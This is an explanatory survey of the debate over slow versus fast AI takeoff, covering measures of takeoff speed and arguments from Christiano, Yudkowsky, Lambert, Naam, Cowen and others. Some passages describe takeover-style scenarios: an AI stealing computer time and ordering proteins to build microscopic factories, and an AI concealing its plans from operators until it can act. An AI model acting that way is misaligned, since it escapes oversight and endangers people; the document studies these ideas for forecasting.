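# Factors that could make a slow AI takeoff more likely

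## What a slow takeoff is and how takeoff speed is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human-level ability to AI far beyond it. Writers usually call the starting point artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually every intellectual task a person can, and the end point superintelligence. Takeoff speed refers to how long the transition takes. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, which is too little time for most institutions to respond. A slow takeoff lasts years or longer, and weaker systems change the world before the strongest arrive.

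The argument over whether to expect a slow or fast takeoff goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought it would take somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff.

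Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which tries to quantify takeoff speed, points out that a slower takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves more time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. A slower takeoff also gives AI longer to spread around the world, which makes it less likely that one company or country gains a commanding lead.

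### Arrival date, duration and smoothness

The word "slow" misleads people. A policymaker who hears that takeoff will be slow may well conclude that powerful AI is a long way off. The blogger Raemon complains of this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. How soon powerful AI arrives (people in the field call this "timelines") is a separate question from how long the transition lasts, and neither determines whether progress runs smoothly or jumps.

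| Year | Gradual history | Abrupt history |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI can do a fifth of the world's intellectual work | AI is a handy tool with little effect on the economy |
| 2031 | AI can do half of it, and firms and armies reorganise around it | Little has changed |
| 2034 | AI reaches human level | Little has changed |
| 2035 | AI is somewhat better than people at most things | AI reaches human level in March and is far beyond it by June |
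| 2037 | AI is far beyond human level | AI has been far beyond human level for two years |

In the gradual history, AI is changing the economy seven years before much happens in the other history, and it reaches human level a year earlier. Measured from human level, its takeoff lasts three years, compared with three months in the other history.

In this table the abrupt history finishes first, but writers disagree about whether that is the normal case. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* notes that on the usual graph of the two, the slow line is above the fast line at every point. Raemon gives a reason to expect this: in a smooth takeoff AI helps to build more AI throughout, while in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to AI development until near the end. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that a more gradual takeoff means shorter timelines however hard AGI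 is to build.

Yudkowsky rejected the picture in the transcript of a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He objected that the date at which superintelligence comes within reach depends on one's beliefs about how thinking ability grows, and that the slow line should reach its high point later than the fast one. Ajeya Cotra, who also writes on AI forecasting, partly agrees. She writes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for the first milestone. Both points can be true, because help from earlier systems brings the date forward if the difficulty of building AGI is fixed, but forecasters disagree about that difficulty, and the gradualists among them tend to give later dates. Some people hope for both an early start and a long transition. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets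 out this position and links it to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, takes its definition of smoothness from the researcher Katja Grace. She defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the past rate. A continuous takeoff stays roughly on trend.

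A slow takeoff can still be very steep. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it climbs from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it climbs from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, though the growth rate is the same. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook that a slow takeoff could also involve surprise breakthroughs. For example, a laboratory might leap to human-level AI overnight and then need fifteen years to get much beyond it. There is also some doubt about which past trend to use, since anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the speed of the nineteenth.

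### The main yardsticks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic measure of takeoff speed, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the clock time between a roughly human-level system and a strongly superintelligent one, whose intelligence is "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists his three categories: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Much of what writers now call a slow takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

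This measure is imprecise because "human-level" and "superintelligent" are both hard to define. Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines often have a weaker form of AGI in mind, which they expect to arrive sooner, so they appear to predict a longer takeoff. AI is also likely to overtake people in some fields well before others, so the researcher Tobias Baumann prefers to measure how quickly autonomous AI's share of economic activity rises.

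Christiano avoids both thresholds by using world economic output. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include a period of growth faster than any on record, followed by still faster growth. The definition assumes that a one-year doubling will eventually happen. The view that AI will never push growth that high therefore counts as neither slow nor fast takeoff, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls it "no takeoff".

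Davidson expresses the same idea as a ratio between successive doubling times of world output. If successive doublings took 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the doubling time would have shrunk by factors of 3, 4 and 2. He calls a factor of 4 or more fast and a factor of 2 or less slow. He calculates that the factor was below 2 for all five doublings since 1913 and between 2 and 3 for the four between 1100 and 1913, and that a factor above 4 plausibly occurred around the agricultural revolution. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be unprecedented since farming took hold, though perhaps not in all of human history. Davidson also uses a simpler economic measure, the time it takes annual world growth to rise from 5% to 20%.

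Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by what people earned from doing them in 2020, so 20% of tasks means tasks that accounted for a fifth of the pay for cognitive work. "Readily" means that the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made them a priority. "Automate" requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks, so a capable system would not count if the world's chips could run only one copy of it. The measure does not include AI's effect on the economy or depend on whether anyone has actually put the AI to work.

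Measured takeoff speed also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so AI progress has already sped up by the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks. Measuring from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do 100% gives a longer takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his summary of the report, this change lowers the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years from about 50% to about 30%.

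Later forecasters have picked milestones closer to the daily work of AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the dates of an "Automated Coder" and of superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group counts the first milestone as reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

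Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On the fast view, software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months, and centuries' worth of technology follows in months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories as well as automated researchers, so physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually. Even on this view, Cotra writes, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

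### Capability and economic impact

Bostrom's measure and Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure track what AI can do, while Christiano's test tracks AI's effect on the world. Davidson calls growth in AI's abilities capabilities takeoff and growth in its effects impact takeoff. Either can be fast while the other is slow.

AI's capability and its economic impact can take off at different speeds. If AI went from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them in eight months, but regulations, safety worries and a shortage of machinery gave way only over several decades, capability would take off fast and impact slowly. If the same increase in capability took eight years, but regulators kept AI out of most of the economy until the final months and firms then adopted it everywhere at once, world output would double in a year without having doubled over the four years before. This second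 takeoff would be slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Christiano's.

Yudkowsky expects an extreme version of this second case. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thinks AI could end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars, because the cars need government approval before they can be sold. In his discussion with Christiano, he predicted that world output would stay on trend until an abrupt end, and he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first.

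Smooth growth does not settle whether a takeoff is slow either, even without regulatory barriers. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that, AI output was about 1% of human output. Over those four years, the total grew from about one unit to two, with ordinary human growth making up the remainder of a full doubling. The takeoff barely counts as slow, because this four-year doubling ends just as the one-year doubling begins.

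If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is an eighth of human output. Over the preceding four years, AI added about 12% to the total, far less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though output grows without a jump in both cases.

World output has other faults as a measure of takeoff speed. In the growth model that Davidson uses, unlimited intellectual labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay the same, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. He also warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, makes a similar argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Still, statisticians already measure output, but not the percentage of cognitive tasks that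 AI could readily automate.

Developers might also deliberately create a gap between capability and impact. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence. He finds that, for many settings of the model, the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

### What goes into AI progress

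A modern AI system is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, specialised chips process an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to produce better answers. Progress therefore depends on chips, algorithms, data and the people who invent the algorithms. These people also use a lot of computing power to test their ideas before the main training run. Researchers often combine chips and algorithms into a single quantity called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the calculations, effective compute doubles even if the chips stay the same.

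Davidson breaks the quantity down further:

effective compute = money spent on training × calculations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. In his illustration, spending grows at 30% a year, calculations per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. With continuous compounding, the combined rate is 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes about 13 years. If only algorithmic efficiency improved and the other two stayed constant, the same increase would take about 35 years.

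The rates need not stay put, however. Better AI attracts more investment, and it can do some of the research on chips and algorithms itself, a loop that Davidson sketches in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. A slow takeoff becomes more likely if something weakens that loop or holds back the use of finished systems. Five factors might do so:

- Hardware: chips, chip factories and power stations are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, so developers might be unable to expand their computing power quickly.
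- Software: each improvement in algorithms might be harder to find than the last, and researchers, human or AI, might have to queue for the computing power to test their ideas.
- Data: developers might run short of useful training material and have to wait for people, experiments or machines to produce more.
- Government restriction: states might limit who can buy chips, how large a training run can be, or where anyone may use the result.
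- Safety work: developers might hold systems back while they test and correct them, and a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, aims to give the world time to get ready.

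## The case for a gradual transition

### Sandberg's list of limits

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg noticed at a workshop how confident people were about the speed of self-improving AI, though they disagreed about what it would be. Some expected it to outrun society's ability to adapt, so that one winner would take everything. Others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and he offered seven candidates. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, reprinted them in order to rebut them:

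- the growth rate of the economy
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, through experiments or contact with an environment
- the complexity of software
- the hardware that AI needs, compared with the hardware that exists
- bandwidth, meaning how much data can move between parts of a system each second
- lightspeed lags, meaning the delay before a signal reaches a distant part of the system

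These limits work on very different timescales. Lightspeed delays might make a scattered system harder to coordinate, but they could hardly stretch a takeoff over years, because light can travel halfway round the world in less than a tenth of a second. The need for investment, experiments and hardware could slow a takeoff that much, since building factories and running physical tests can take years.

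Any one of the seven limits could be enough to slow takeoff. For example, an AI that writes flawless software still can't make progress without chips to run it on. If each limit had an independent one-in-five chance of delaying takeoff by years, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 79%. But the limits aren't independent, since investment buys hardware and a smarter AI may need fewer experiments. Sandberg also asked which limits matter most and how anyone could find out, and listing possible limits doesn't answer either question.

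### Worse versions come first

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff works without knowing which input will run short. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from a commonplace about technology, that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some future AI could make world output double in a year.
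2. A slightly worse AI is easier to build, so somebody can build it sooner.
3. The slightly worse AI would produce growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
4. Because it is worth so much, companies and governments will pay to build it and use it.
5. The stronger AI therefore arrives in a world that its predecessor has already changed.

The same reasoning applies to the predecessor, which had a slightly worse predecessor of its own. Repeating the argument for each earlier system suggests gradual progress rather than a sudden jump, which is why Christiano expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

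The profit motive provides much of the case for a gradual transition. In an essay passage included in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagines a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of "absurd profits". A sudden leap would mean that investors had missed these profits.

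Christiano uses the same reasoning against several arguments for a fast takeoff. If someone argues that AI will improve itself, he replies that a worse AI will already have been improving itself, only more slowly. If someone argues that powerful AI will spread much faster than today's systems, he replies that systems in between will spread at an intermediate speed.

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* cites the history of technology as evidence. He thinks gradual improvement has a great record there, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Computers, ships and chess programs all improved gradually. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* warns that a debater can get any answer by choosing among the many possible comparisons. The historical record is a reason to start out expecting gradual change, but it can't show that AI will improve gradually, as ships did, rather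 than abruptly, as nuclear weapons did.

### Where the argument could fail

Christiano assumes that a slightly worse design performs only slightly worse. Yudkowsky objects that an AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights would not necessarily have 95% of the ability of one built with all 20. He points out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

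He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next and a tiny difference in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. A thousand neutrons dwindle to about seven after 5,000 generations if each produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grow to about 148,000 if each produces 1.001.

Christiano thinks the best evidence for such a threshold in intelligence is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains but very different effects on the world. He still finds the comparison weak, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could release a great deal of unused potential. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they would find such an easy gain early.

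The value of an AI's abilities may rise unevenly even if the abilities themselves improve smoothly. Yudkowsky questions the benefit of designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design time no longer delays vaccination. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would have reason not to act on them, while one that could hide all of them might act. Smooth progress in concealment would then produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

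The most serious gap in Christiano's argument is that it doesn't establish how long the weaker system would precede the stronger one, which could be five years or five days. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a deliberately forced comparison. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian period correspond to the history of AI since 1955, then the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year. On that timescale, the intermediate systems Christiano predicts would exist, but not for long enough to double the economy. A takeoff lasting several years would also require some limit on how much AI can improve in a year. According to the same article, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

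### Friction in the self-improvement loop

In March 2026, the language-model researcher Nathan Lambert described what such limits might look like in AI development in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects. Lambert agrees that AI is already central to AI development, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI to keep producing better AI, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and he names three sources of it.

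One argument for a gradual transition is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set. But a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that automated model design caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job.

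Another is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and fewer still for 300 or 400. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. If 90% of a project can run in parallel, ten workers finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one would, but ten thousand finish it slightly less than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Lambert expects that remaining part to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time that experiments take.

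However, better methods of organising agents could raise p. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* cites Anthropic's agent teams as an example. Its author thinks such methods have historically improved fast enough that a lack of research inputs has been the more important bottleneck. That could change if automation made those inputs grow extremely quickly.

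The remaining source of friction Lambert describes is office politics, which he considers a minor obstacle. Companies have to decide who gets expensive computing power, and he doubts they will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to run experiments from start to finish.

Lambert concludes from this that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. That would require more than some loss in each cycle of the loop. If each cycle wasted a constant 30% of its gains, progress could still be exponential, just slower. For progress to be linear, the losses have to grow along with the gains. Lambert expects they will, with more loss and repetition as developers add computing power and agents. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. But he offers no measurement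 of how fast the losses grow.

Some people who expect a fast takeoff accept part of this argument. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He and Lambert disagree more about how long this weakness will last than about whether today's systems have it.

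In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration so far.

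A simple model, not Naam's own, illustrates his estimate. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement g times as large, and so on. If g is below 1, the total improvement is 1/(1 − g) times the original one. If the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to reach a g of 1, then g is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and self-improvement would add only about 11–25% to what people achieved without it. At a g of 1 or more, the total has no limit. The estimate describes the loop as it was in 2026, and better AI could strengthen the loop. Naam says that he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

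Even in a strong feedback loop, each cycle takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time, and shows that AI ability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If successive generations took 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. If training and testing a new system always took at least three months, at most four generations would fit into a year.

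This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but a weaker one against a fast takeoff. Four generations in a year, each ten times more capable than the last, would still make AI ten thousand times more capable.

### Slow sectors of the economy

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects a gradual takeoff. His first argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) is based on the Baumol-Bowen cost disease, the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheap, and people spend more of their money on things that haven't become cheap, such as teaching and care.

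Suppose that AI raises output by 20% a year in half the economy, measured by spending, while the other half grows by 1%. The whole economy grows by about 10.5%. If falling prices then shrink the fast-growing sector's share of spending to a tenth, overall growth drops to 2.9%, even though AI still raises that sector's output by 20% a year. Cowen thinks that much of the economy already consists of inefficient, government-run or subsidised sectors that won't adopt AI quickly. He suggests that AI enthusiasts who doubt this sit in on a meeting of a university's faculty senate.

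Cowen adds that whatever AI can't speed up becomes more important as everything else gets faster. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, how quickly regulators approved them would determine how many reached patients. Economists use the O-ring model to describe work in which the weakest member of a team sets the standard for the whole team. Cowen expects that member to be a human before long, so much of a better AI's extra intelligence would go to waste.

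Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. At 2% growth an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 2.5% in about 28. The difference is large over a few decades, but many people would hardly notice it from one year to the next. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to be faster. He also notes that North American growth has rarely been far from 2% since 1600, which he admits he can't fully explain.

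All of this concerns AI's impact rather than its capability, since slow decision-making at universities would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Cowen's argument about impact would weaken if AI and robots could do the work of the slow sectors and people let them, because those sectors would then no longer be slow.

### Years or decades

These writers disagree about how gradual the transition will be. Hanson expected decades or centuries, and Cowen expects AI to change the economy over decades. Christiano expects a few years of growth faster than any in history. Lambert expects lossy self-improvement to last for a few years and doesn't say what follows. Naam expects progress that is very rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, but without a sudden explosion.

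Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He writes in his introduction that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way. By November, he had grown more sceptical that discussions of AI safety should centre on such an event (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

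Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate most AI research and dramatically speed it up from the claims that this will quickly produce superintelligence and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Lambert and Naam mainly dispute the runaway speed-up, while Cowen disputes the rapid transformation. Christiano could accept all these claims, provided weaker systems had already transformed the world.

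Different observations would therefore count against each view:

| Writer | What should stay gradual | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The rise in AI's impact before the strongest systems arrive | World output doubles within one year without first doubling over four |
| Lambert | Gains from using AI to build AI | Thousands of agents prove nearly as useful per agent as the first few, or AI finds the next major training method by itself |
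| Naam | AI progress, because the loop is too weak to sustain itself | Measurements show a loop five to ten times stronger, or progress clearly runs away |
| Cowen | Economic growth | Growth rises far beyond the extra half-point a year |

Only Christiano explicitly states his test. He also says that he would be "pretty persuaded" by an argument for a fast takeoff nearly as strong as the argument that nuclear weapons would arrive with a jump. Naam calls for better data, while the tests for Lambert and Cowen follow from their arguments. Evidence against Lambert or Naam would probably appear inside AI companies, before any evidence against the others. Christiano's test would give no warning, because it would detect a fast takeoff only after output had doubled within a year.

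## The case for a fast transition

### Good's argument

The case for a fast takeoff goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. With its unstated steps filled in, his argument runs as follows:

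1. People will be able to build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than the people who designed the machine.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

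Good also thought it fairly probable that a machine built at double the cost of a human-level one would be ultraintelligent. He was answering the objection that human-level machines would be pointless. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method, and Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. His answer is an early form of the claim that human level is not a natural stopping place, though he offered no evidence for the doubling figure. He expected the first machine to be extremely expensive and doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million for it.

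It is hard to deny that a machine meeting Good's definition could design a slightly better one. But the improvement might be tiny or take decades, and Good didn't discuss how long each step would take.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tried to fill this gap by treating the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed, which lets it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who identified the extra premise Good's argument needs: an increase in a system's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the original. But if the first improvement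 is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total gain never reaches 22%.

Yudkowsky sketches what different returns would mean for the world:

- **Fizzle.** Easy discoveries go first, and performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and wouldn't be worth their cost.
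- **Combustion.** Returns resemble those of human civilisation, whose output has grown roughly exponentially. AI gradually takes over more of the work and the economy speeds up, but no single AI races ahead of the rest.
- **Explosion.** An AI's improvements quickly pay for further and larger ones, and it leaves everyone else behind.

He defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that people have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further progress, but have never been able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth curve to be far steeper than humanity's.

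The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how soon each gain can be reinvested. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction illustrates this. The pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942 produced 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction would have died out without them. If the pile had reached 1.0006 on immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

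Waiting for new chip factories would slow an AI's self-improvement, much as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky's fast scenario therefore starts with improvements that don't require new factories. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on existing computers. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories by email, and use them to build microscopic factories.

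The order of events in this story now looks doubtful. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky described AlphaFold 2, a specialised program from DeepMind, as good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. AlphaFold 2 could not redesign itself, yet it solved a problem that he had placed after the start of an intelligence explosion. That is some evidence for the gradual view, though it also shows that AI can remove an obstacle that held up biologists for decades.

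Yudkowsky's general reply to proposed bottlenecks is that a rational agent looks for a way around whatever blocks it, unlike a heap of uranium when a physicist inserts a neutron-absorbing rod. An AI that was short of chips would look for algorithms that needed fewer. This is a fair point, but companies also look for ways around their shortages, and they still have to wait for chip factories. Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he asked for formal models that evidence could prove wrong.

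### What human evolution suggests

Nobody has yet observed a mind repeatedly redesigning itself, so both sides use human evolution as evidence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split several million years ago, hundreds of thousands of generations back. That is very slow in calendar time, but the biological change was modest compared with what it made possible. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world.

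He infers that better minds did not become drastically harder to find, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". He also infers that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities, since natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains can also build nuclear power stations.

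Christiano replies that evolution never selected for technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness throughout. He gives two reasons why evolution left such large gains unused. It can't look ahead to the skills that will matter to an animal's distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a lot.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) called Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures" argument and doubted both of its claims. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is only 15%.

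One of Ngo's reasons is that culture may become useful abruptly, regardless of what evolution selects for. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts about ten steps before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts about twenty, so a small gain in copying accuracy doubles how long knowledge survives. Ngo also thought that developers might spend long periods pursuing the wrong approaches while easy improvements accumulated elsewhere. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he didn't trust such a long chain of sub-arguments to settle the question.

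Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defended Christiano in the discussion below Ngo's essay. He gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra after years of related work and learns it quickly, so that a graph of their algebra skill shows a leap that a graph of their physics skill doesn't. Shah thinks the leap from chimpanzees to humans similarly looks sudden because it appears on a measure that evolution wasn't selecting for. Yudkowsky replied that a small change still had enormous effects, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could stumble on another such change. He accepts that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability directly.

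Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the leap came when humans became able to pass on what they learned, instead of losing most of it at death as other animals do. He estimates that culture then advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived. He sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI, because developers don't train their systems by letting each one learn for a lifetime, deleting it and slightly adjusting the next.

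Evolution therefore makes a fast transition plausible, but it doesn't show how fast the transition would be. It is a single case, and nobody knows how to convert years of natural selection into months of AI research.

### The 2011 reply to Sandberg

Loosemore and his co-author, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, answered Sandberg's seven limits one by one. They wanted to show that AI could go from human level to 100 or 1,000 times human level. They measured the time from when an AI good enough to do AI research began work at a laboratory, so the time needed to build that AI didn't count.

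Their reply about money has held up best. In 2011 they called investment in AGI "noticeably weak", but predicted that governments would spare no effort once an explosion seemed possible. Investors moved even sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed a total of more than $10 trillion in AI capital spending by the end of the decade. They also discussed the scarcity of computing power, so ample funding has not removed every other shortage.

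Loosemore and Goertzel were also right to stress copying. A human expert takes decades to train and can't be duplicated, whereas a laboratory can run many copies of a skilled AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years. Loosemore and Goertzel thought it "profoundly unlikely" that such copies would have to wait for one another, because research divides into many separate problems, but Lambert's experience of managing agents suggests they were too confident.

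Their reply about experiments was that companies complain about the cost of scientists, not the slowness of natural processes. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of both at once. That is a good reason to think that a few more scientists would speed up research, but a much weaker reason to think that a thousand times as many would, since ending one shortage tends to expose another.

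Their reply about software has aged worst. They wrote that an AI that found its own code too complex to improve could instead develop hardware that ran a thousand times faster. They made the same argument about bandwidth and lightspeed delays, noting that neurons are far slower than electronics. But developing faster hardware requires experiments and factories, so it is subject to other items on Sandberg's list.

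They made their most important concession about hardware. If the first AGI needed a world-class supercomputer, people might build hundreds of them, but probably not a million within a couple of years. The AGI's intelligence might then take five years to double, especially if its owners moved slowly, compared with two months for an AI that ran on ordinary computers. A thousandfold increase requires about ten doublings, which would take 50 years at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

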